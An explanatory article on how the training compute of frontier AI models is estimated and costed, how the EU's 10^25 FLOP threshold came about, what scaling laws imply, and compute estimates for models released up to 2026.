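# How much compute it takes to train a frontier AI model from scratch, and how existing models reduce it

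## What is training compute, and how is it estimated?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. GPT-4 and its first rivals each took roughly 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), which the European Union's AI Act has since made a regulatory threshold. Researchers and lawmakers count compute because it roughly predicts what a model can do, and capability itself is hard to measure. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the prediction error of language models falls smoothly as model size, data and compute grow, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Two models trained with equal compute can still differ considerably in capability, because better algorithms and data get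 more out of each operation.

FLOP is a count of operations, whereas FLOP/s is the speed of a chip, and the plural "FLOPs" can be read as either. Some papers instead use the petaflop-day, which is the work done by a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Chips can also multiply and add in a single instruction, and authors disagree on whether to count that as one operation or two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models, counts it as two in its methods page, *Estimation*, as chip makers do. Epoch does not adjust for precision, so a 16-bit multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one.

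A language model is a neural network, a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Meta's Llama 3 models, a token of English text averages about four characters. During training, the model receives text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training software then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Training repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

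That first stage, traditionally the largest, is pretraining, which produces the base model. A base model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers go on to post-training, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built the family, defines as any training outside pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on worked examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. In late 2024, post-training could take very little compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 5,000 chip-hours for it out of a total of 2.788 million. Post-training takes a larger share for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 258,000 chip-hours for MiniMax-M1's reinforcement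 learning stage alone. An estimate that covers only pretraining therefore leaves out more than it used to.

### Counting operations: C = 6ND

Most published figures for training compute come from the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 in 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To predict a token, the network runs a forward pass, in which each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the chip adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. Learning from the prediction takes a backward pass, which involves two calculations for each layer. One finds how the error would change with each of the layer's weights, which shows which way to adjust them. The other finds how the error would change with each of the layer's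 inputs, which is needed for the same calculations in the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, so the backward pass adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND over a training run of D tokens.

Updating the weights takes almost no compute by comparison, because it happens only once per batch, and a batch in Llama 3's main pretraining stage held 16 million tokens.

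The largest amount of computation the formula leaves out is for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones in its window. Attention takes more compute as the window gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues give a term for it, which for the largest Llama 3 model adds about 4% to the forward pass at the 8,192-token window that Meta used for most of pretraining. At the 131,072-token window of the last pretraining stage, it would add roughly two thirds, though only for the tokens in that stage. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps the term for precision and notes that others typically drop it.

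The estimate also depends on which parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, whereas the later "Chinchilla" work on scaling counted all parameters (*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, 2024). The choice matters for small models, where the table is a large share of the total, but makes little difference for frontier models. In the largest Llama 3 model, the table holds about 2 billion of the 405 billion parameters. The formula is still in everyday use, and *UberWeb* (2026) calls it the standard approximation and applies it to fifteen recent models.

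Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the family, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same number. That is weak confirmation, since Meta very likely used the same formula.

DeepSeek-V3 needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model. In the ordinary ("dense") design every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a mixture of experts, the feed-forward part of a layer, where most of the parameters sit, consists of many separate blocks called experts. For each token a small router scores how well the token suits each expert, picks the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs in proportion to those scores. A few shared experts see every token. The rest sit idle for that token: they multiply nothing on the forward pass, and they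 need no gradients on the backward pass. Only 37 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters are active for any one token, so N is 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own cost formulas and gets 2.9 × 10^24 for the same model, about 12% below the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24.

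When a developer publishes N and D, the compute estimate is accurate to within some tens of per cent, which is enough for most purposes. But the developers of the largest models have mostly stopped publishing them.

### Estimating from chips and time

An analyst who doesn't know N and D can estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed the run achieved.

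Utilisation is never close to 100%. Chips wait for numbers to arrive from memory, which has improved more slowly than processors. In a large cluster they also wait for each other across the network, and some work does not divide evenly among them. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%. Meta reports that the main training stage of Llama 3.1 405B, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, ran at 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, or 41% of the peak.

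Epoch illustrates the hardware method with an image model that OpenAI described as needing roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. The V100's peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 30% utilisation, 2,500 days of training comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the precision and utilisation here are both assumptions. For one medical model, the unreported precision and chip settings alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 also uses the hardware method, with inputs from second-hand reports.

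The method also works in reverse, as a check on the formula. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of pretraining on H800 chips, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 15 trillion tokens and 6 million H200 chip-hours for Apertus-70B, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. Both speeds are plausible for these chips and a little below Meta's 4 × 10^14. If DeepSeek had understated its tokens or chip-hours several times over, its calculated speed would probably look implausible.

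### Estimating from benchmark scores

For many closed models, neither set of inputs is public, so Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's performance instead. It collects scores on standard tests for models whose compute is known, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each test. It then uses each curve to estimate how much compute a typical model would have needed to reach the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median over all available tests.

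Epoch AI tested the method by hiding models with known compute, one at a time, and estimating each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was fairly close, at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP against an actual 3.8 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24, against an actual 1.0 × 10^24. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the 10^25 threshold, since its actual compute was 7.9 × 10^24.

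The two overestimates point to the method's main weakness, which is its assumption that the hidden model turned compute into test scores about as efficiently as the models behind the curve. If a developer had better data or algorithms, or trained on a stronger model's outputs, the method will suggest that it used more compute than it did. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which get much of their score from extra computation while answering, or for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models on the curve. It also warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, since that would be circular.

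These limits matter more each year because the newest closed models are the kind that the curves fit worst. Epoch AI grades each entry in its database by how far off it might be. It intends "Confident" figures to be right within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" ones within 10 and "Speculative" ones within 30. If a speculative estimate is 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, which covers both a modest open model and one trained with far more compute than the original GPT-4.

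### What 10^25 FLOP takes in chips, time and money

At Meta's speed of 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), 10^25 FLOP would take one chip 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or 6.9 million GPU-hours. That is almost 800 years on a single chip, or 29 days on 10,000 chips.

That speed reflects good practice on a well-tuned cluster. At the 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per GPU that the Apertus figures imply, the same job takes 9.3 million GPU-hours, or 39 days on ten thousand chips. Neither estimate includes time lost to breakdowns, which are common in runs of this size. Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone while pretraining Llama 3.1 405B.

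If renting an H100 costs $3 an hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million at Meta's speed and $28 million at the slower one. That assumed price is in the middle of current rates. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals at $2.74 on October 16, 2026, and a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same week, though big customers seldom pay the advertised price. The composite of spot and contract prices in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* is $2.82. DeepSeek assumed $2 for its H800s in 2024.

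| Price basis | Dollars per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP at 6.9 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's assumption, 2024 | 2.00 | $13.9 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | 2.74 | $19.0 million |
| Spot and contract composite | 2.82 | $19.6 million |
| Round assumption | 3.00 | $20.8 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | 3.53 | $24.5 million |

The cheapest contracts for renting a chip from 2022 rose from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's price history. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand for Anthropic's Claude and for open models, along with newly funded companies looking for chips. Because a dollar figure for a given amount of compute can become too high or too low as prices change, the FLOP figure is more useful to remember. The order of magnitude in dollars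 is more stable. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, using cloud prices from December 2023, so 10^25 FLOP would again cost tens of millions.

These estimates cover only one successful training run. DeepSeek's widely cited figure of $5.576 million is the cost of 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each. According to the company's report, that figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. A company trying to reproduce the model without already knowing which architecture, algorithms and data to use would pay much more.

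### What counts as "from scratch"

A developer can reuse several things from earlier work, including the recipe, and the term "from scratch" is stricter or looser depending on which of them it excludes.

Training "from scratch" usually means only that training began from random weights, with no parameters copied from an existing model. Llama 3.1 405B and the DeepSeek-V3 base model were both trained this way.

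In the strict sense, "from scratch" also excludes synthetic data, meaning training data that an earlier model wrote or rewrote. The finished DeepSeek-V3 doesn't meet this definition, because DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 series of models to teach it to reason during post-training. This is a case of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. Even a base model may not meet the definition, because chatbots have written part of the web since late 2022, and a developer who crawls the web today will collect some of their text unintentionally.

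The strictest sense of "from scratch" excludes any knowledge gained from earlier models, and probably no current frontier model comes close to meeting it. For Llama 3, for example, Meta used the chat version of Llama 2 to judge whether web pages met its quality requirements, trained small classifiers on those judgments, and used the classifiers to select pretraining text. This added no text written by Llama 2 to the data, but Llama 2's judgments affected which text was selected. Meta also trained a series of small models, with compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, to estimate how large the main model should be. Extrapolating from them gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion training tokens, very close to what Meta then used. For a later model, DeepSeek reused two main parts of the architecture it had already tested in DeepSeek-V2.

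When a developer builds on existing models, the training compute estimate depends on whether it includes the compute used to make them. Marginal compute is only what the developer adds. Cumulative compute also includes what went into the starting model, the teacher model and the synthetic data.

To make Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B, a model for South-East Asian languages, its developers continued pretraining Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 200 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, their marginal compute was 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^11), or 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Cumulative compute, which includes the roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the original model, was about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, some 76 times as much. If Llama 3.1 405B had generated 10 billion of those tokens, marginal compute would have risen by about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or a tenth, because generating text takes only forward passes, at 2N FLOP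 per token. Cumulative compute would have risen to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, because it would also include all the compute used to train the 405B model.

Marginal compute measures what a newcomer with access to the earlier models would need to use, while cumulative compute measures everything that was needed to produce the model. It is not always clear which of the two a published figure represents. Epoch AI's totals include the compute of any pretrained base model that serves as a component, with fine-tuning in a separate column, so they are closer to cumulative compute in how they treat reused weights. Cumulative figures cannot be added up across models, because shared compute would be counted more than once. A thousand descendants of Llama 3.1 70B would each include its 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which Meta used only once.

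## Where does the figure of 10^25 FLOP come from?

The figure of 10^25 FLOP comes from estimates of GPT-4's training compute and from the EU AI Act. Analysts estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. In December 2023, EU negotiators set 10^25 as the level above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and they chose it to cover GPT-4. Neither the estimate nor the law establishes that a model as capable as GPT-4 needs that much compute.

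### GPT-4 and the models around it

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its size or its training compute. Epoch AI puts the training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the estimate low-precision. The most widely repeated account, which OpenAI has never confirmed, has about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their peak speed. With 95 days and 34% utilisation, that gives:

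25,000 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) × (3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A second figure at this scale came directly from a developer, the start-up Inflection AI, which reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its Inflection-2 model in November 2023. It later said the next version, Inflection-2.5, took 40% of GPT-4's compute. If that version used as much as Inflection-2, GPT-4 would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to Epoch's estimate. This is weak support for the estimate, because Inflection may have relied on the same rumours as everyone else.

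GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which puts its training compute at 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. GPT-4 therefore took nearly 70 times as much. GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs and pick up simple tasks from a few examples, but it was unreliable at almost anything that required several steps. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, where guessing gives 25%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, GPT-3 solved practically none and GPT-4 solved 67%. GPT-4 could also take images as input.

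Compute doesn't explain the whole gap, because between the two models OpenAI also learned to train on large amounts of code and to use human feedback in post-training.

### How legislators arrived at 10^26 and 10^25

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its first position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. That position contained no compute threshold, and neither did the European Parliament's position of June 2023, which placed duties on every foundation model, as legislators then called general-purpose models. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a history of these negotiations, the idea of a threshold entered the debate late. The history points to a prominent paper from July 2023 that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a level above which a model might have dangerous capabilities.

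The United States was the first to set a threshold of this kind. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the Department of Commerce set more detailed criteria. The order does not explain the number, so the reasons have to be inferred. The threshold was almost five times the estimated compute for GPT-4 and above that of every model then known. The duty would therefore have applied only to the next generation of models, which makes sense for a rule meant to give the government early notice. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) notes that the order also had a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order's drafters evidently did not think that danger starts at the same level of compute for all models. President Trump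 revoked the order in January 2025.

The main dispute in Brussels in autumn 2023 was whether to have binding rules for these models. Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed stricter rules for a top tier of models. Agence Europe reported that France, Germany and Italy opposed this. Google (2023) argued that compute, training data and user numbers were unsuitable criteria, and wanted a code of practice for the most advanced models instead.

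Among those who accepted a compute threshold, proposals ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, according to The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a think tank, counted how many private-sector models each of the higher thresholds would cover and estimated what a developer would have to invest to build one:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it, December 2023 | Investment per model |
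|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10 | €61 million |
| 10^25 | 2 (one unconfirmed) | €234 million |
| 10^26 | 0 | €1,993 million |

These investments are far higher than the roughly $21 million cost of renting enough chips for 10^25 FLOP, because they include buying the chips and other hardware and paying staff for a year. The Future Society used them to argue for a lower threshold. It estimated that even under the Parliament's strict version of the rules, compliance would add only 1.34% to the investment in a model at 10^24 FLOP, and 0.42% at 10^25.

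As late as 28 November, the draft still used the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gave two main ways a model could qualify as a systemic risk. One was "high-impact capabilities", which the draft presumed above that threshold. The other was reach, which it presumed once a model had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A new AI Office could also designate models itself, taking into account their number of parameters, the size or quality of their training data, their training cost and their benchmark scores.

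Negotiators settled the rules for these models in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. The resulting compromise text set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, as Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) noted. Nine days earlier, the threshold had been 10^26 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers from the following week, explains that the threshold "captures the currently most advanced" models, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Commission added that these models' capabilities were not yet well enough understood, and called FLOP "a first proxy" for capability. Including GPT-4 would resolve a problem in the November draft, which defined high-impact capabilities as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. GPT-4 was the most advanced model on the market, yet it fell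 well below the draft's 10^26 threshold. It exceeded the 10^25 threshold by a factor of about two.

The EU based the threshold on models that already existed, and nobody appears to have identified a danger that begins at 10^25 FLOP. Hacker (2023), a law professor, immediately objected that the threshold was too high because it would cover only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two others. Fortune (2023) reported that only GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, would automatically qualify, but it mistakenly gave the threshold in operations per second instead of total operations.

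The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP figure as technology develops. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

### What scaling laws say about a run of this size

Scaling laws are a natural place to check whether 10^25 FLOP has any significance of its own. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training tokens. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed their earlier model Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and less than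 a quarter of the training text.

With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, and the 6ND rule becomes:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

For 10^25 FLOP, this gives about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. For 10^23 FLOP, it gives 29 billion parameters and 0.58 trillion tokens. A hundred times as much compute is therefore enough to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

Real models often depart from this ratio. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, but by the Chinchilla rule it should have used the same compute to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 suggested a best ratio of about 41 tokens per parameter at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it also depends on the data and the model's design. Many developers train smaller models on even more text because small models are cheaper to run.

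The DeepMind researchers also fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is their estimate of how unpredictable the text is even for a perfect model. The second term is the error that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the error from limited data. Using the formula with the 20-to-1 ratio gives these predictions:

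| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2.01 | 13.4% |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 | 14.7% |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 15.7% |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 | 16.5% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining avoidable loss, with no sudden change at 10^25 FLOP. Researchers at Epoch AI later found errors in the fit and published different constants, but their curve is also smooth.

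The formula also doesn't show what a model can do at a given loss. Going from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP raises the typical probability of the correct token by little more than two percentage points, yet models trained with these two amounts of compute can differ enormously on exams and programming tasks. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, though some researchers have argued that much of this suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting most steps right. On either view, different tasks become feasible at different levels of compute, and a scaling law for loss can't identify one level at which a model becomes general-purpose.

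That line is partly a matter of definition, and the AI Act sets it much lower. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* quotes a recital saying that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as displaying "significant generality". Training a billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 80,000 times less than 10^25. Commission guidelines from July 2025 instead use 10^23 FLOP as an indicative criterion, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

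### Is 10^25 FLOP a minimum?

Nobody has shown that training a model like GPT-4 requires 10^25 FLOP, though people sometimes describe the figure that way. Showing it would require proving that no method could reach the same capability with less. The early developers weren't trying to find the minimum. A company planning a large training run usually starts from the chips it can get and the money it can spend, then tries to make the best model it can with them. The compute it uses is evidence that this amount was enough with its methods, but much weaker evidence that half as much would have failed.

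The compute needed to reach a given loss depends on the training method. DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of 1.85 for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. At GPT-3's ratio, the formula predicts that reaching the same loss would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Switching to the Chinchilla ratio, which DeepMind published in 2022, therefore saves two thirds of the compute. Improvements in data, architecture and post-training can lower the requirement further.

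Inflection-2.5, one of the first challengers to GPT-4, may already have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Inflection said in March 2024 that the model came close to GPT-4's performance with 40% of the compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch still lists it at 1.0 × 10^25, assuming that it took at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2. DeepSeek-V3 is a clearer example, since it outperformed the original GPT-4 on most standard tests at the end of 2024 with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model can therefore match GPT-4 with less than 10^25 FLOP, and the compute needed falls as methods improve. The Commission allowed for this in 2023, when it said that the threshold could go down as well as up, depending partly on the compute needed for a given level of performance.

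I would still not discard the figure.

The figure of 10^25 FLOP is a good order-of-magnitude estimate of the compute needed to train a GPT-4-class model with the methods of 2022 to 2024. Several developers used close to that amount. Among models whose compute Epoch AI did not infer from benchmark scores, it lists Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the Chinese model GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10^25, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B at 1.8 × 10^25 and Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25. Falcon-180B was the largest downloadable model by compute in early 2024. Rahman and colleagues put it at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and its developers placed it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ability. These companies had similar budgets and had all heard roughly how large GPT-4 was, so the similarity of their figures is weaker evidence of how much compute was needed than if they had worked in isolation, but it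 still makes it unlikely that 10^23 FLOP would have been enough at the time.

An order-of-magnitude figure also allows for the uncertainty in the GPT-4 estimate. If the true figure were half or double Epoch's, it would still be between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The DeepMind formula predicts that halving or doubling the compute changes the loss by less than 0.02.

Training compute is also useful to regulators because developers know it early. Companies have to reserve chips in advance for large training runs, so they can tell whether a model will pass 10^25 FLOP before they finish training it and before anyone can test what it does.

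## How much compute do frontier models take now?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the largest training run with a public estimate. The run took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 94 times the EU threshold and about 45 times the estimate for GPT-4. But Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Models of broadly similar ability can therefore differ about tenfold in training compute, and perhaps by more.

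### The models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch grades nine of the entries "high-precision", fourteen "low-precision" and ten "speculative". Most of the high-precision figures come from known parameter and token counts. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video generators Sora and Veo. Epoch included these eight because they performed well and their developers had enough chips for a training run of that size.

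Of the 25 models with a compute figure, 23 used between 1.0 and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The median is 2.5 × 10^25, barely more than GPT-4 used. Some of these models are as old as GPT-4, but most of the newer ones didn't use much more compute. Epoch also lists 22 models that are probably below the threshold but could be above it.

The two models above 10^26 FLOP are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 with a high-precision grade, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. For Opus 4, Epoch starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably took 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP, and assumes that Anthropic scaled up from there. This gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, much of which is below 10^26.

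### Estimates for the 2026 models

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Epoch's database, as republished by the statistics site Our World in Data. It includes both pretraining and later training, according to the definitions in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. It is probably less accurate than its two digits suggest. When Epoch bases an estimate on a leak or the size of a data centre, it normally allows for the true value being up to ten times higher or lower.

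In September, a summary by Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. So the record only doubled in the 19 months between Grok-3 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the record would have grown almost 13-fold in those 19 months. Larger runs may have gone unreported, because about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch counts as notable have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

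The best evidence on Claude comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that most of this year's releases took less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them much less. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The statement helps Anthropic's case for lower compute thresholds in law, which it has argued for since June, but Anthropic also has training records that outside estimators lack.

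The statement covers "most" models, so the largest could still be above 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who builds detailed outside estimates of training runs, says the statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable having used more, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series, but halved the hardware guess after the announcement and now thinks some of those models took less than 10^26. Nesov also works through a case that assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.

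There seems to be no public estimate good enough to quote for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or the leading Chinese open-weight models of 2026. The Chinese models are easier to estimate in principle, because anyone who downloads one can work out its active parameters. The developer then only has to disclose the number of training tokens for the 6ND rule to give an estimate. For example, a model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would take 450 trillion tokens, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek used.

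| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Second-hand hardware details |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware and training time |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 to about 4 × 10^26 | Benchmark scores; likely cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculation from earlier models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch's estimate |
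| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch's judgment |
| Most 2026 Claude models | 2026 | Below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement |
| Claude Mythos and Fable | 2026 | No firm figure, possibly above 10^26 | Outside guesses |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | Epoch's estimate |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | 2026 | No firm figure | |

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT than for the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

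How much less depends on GPT-4.5, for which estimates range from 6.4 × 10^25 to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The low estimate is in Epoch AI's list and is based on benchmark scores. The high one is based on cost. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, so $400 million would have bought 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The same article also uses $200 million as a round figure for GPT-4.5's pretraining, which would have bought 2 × 10^26 FLOP at that rate.

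The higher figures are more plausible. The benchmark method assumes typical efficiency, so it gives too low a number for a large run with disappointing results. GPT-4.5 seems to have been such a run. Epoch's Josh You says in Transformer's late-2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The score curves also flatten towards the top, where a few extra points can correspond to a large difference in compute.

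Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5 is that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they learned to train reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch estimates very roughly that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million.

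OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. But reasoning training takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial is slower and more expensive on a large model. It also needs suitable tasks and data, which take time to prepare. OpenAI was short of time, since Anthropic's models had been better than its own at coding and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users, though Epoch isn't sure how much that mattered.

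OpenAI also lacked the chips for another hundredfold step, which would have meant a pretraining run of about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI would need at least 200,000 GPUs for that, and probably more, You told Transformer. At the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.1, 200,000 H100s would take 145 days. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, many of them busy serving users or running experiments.

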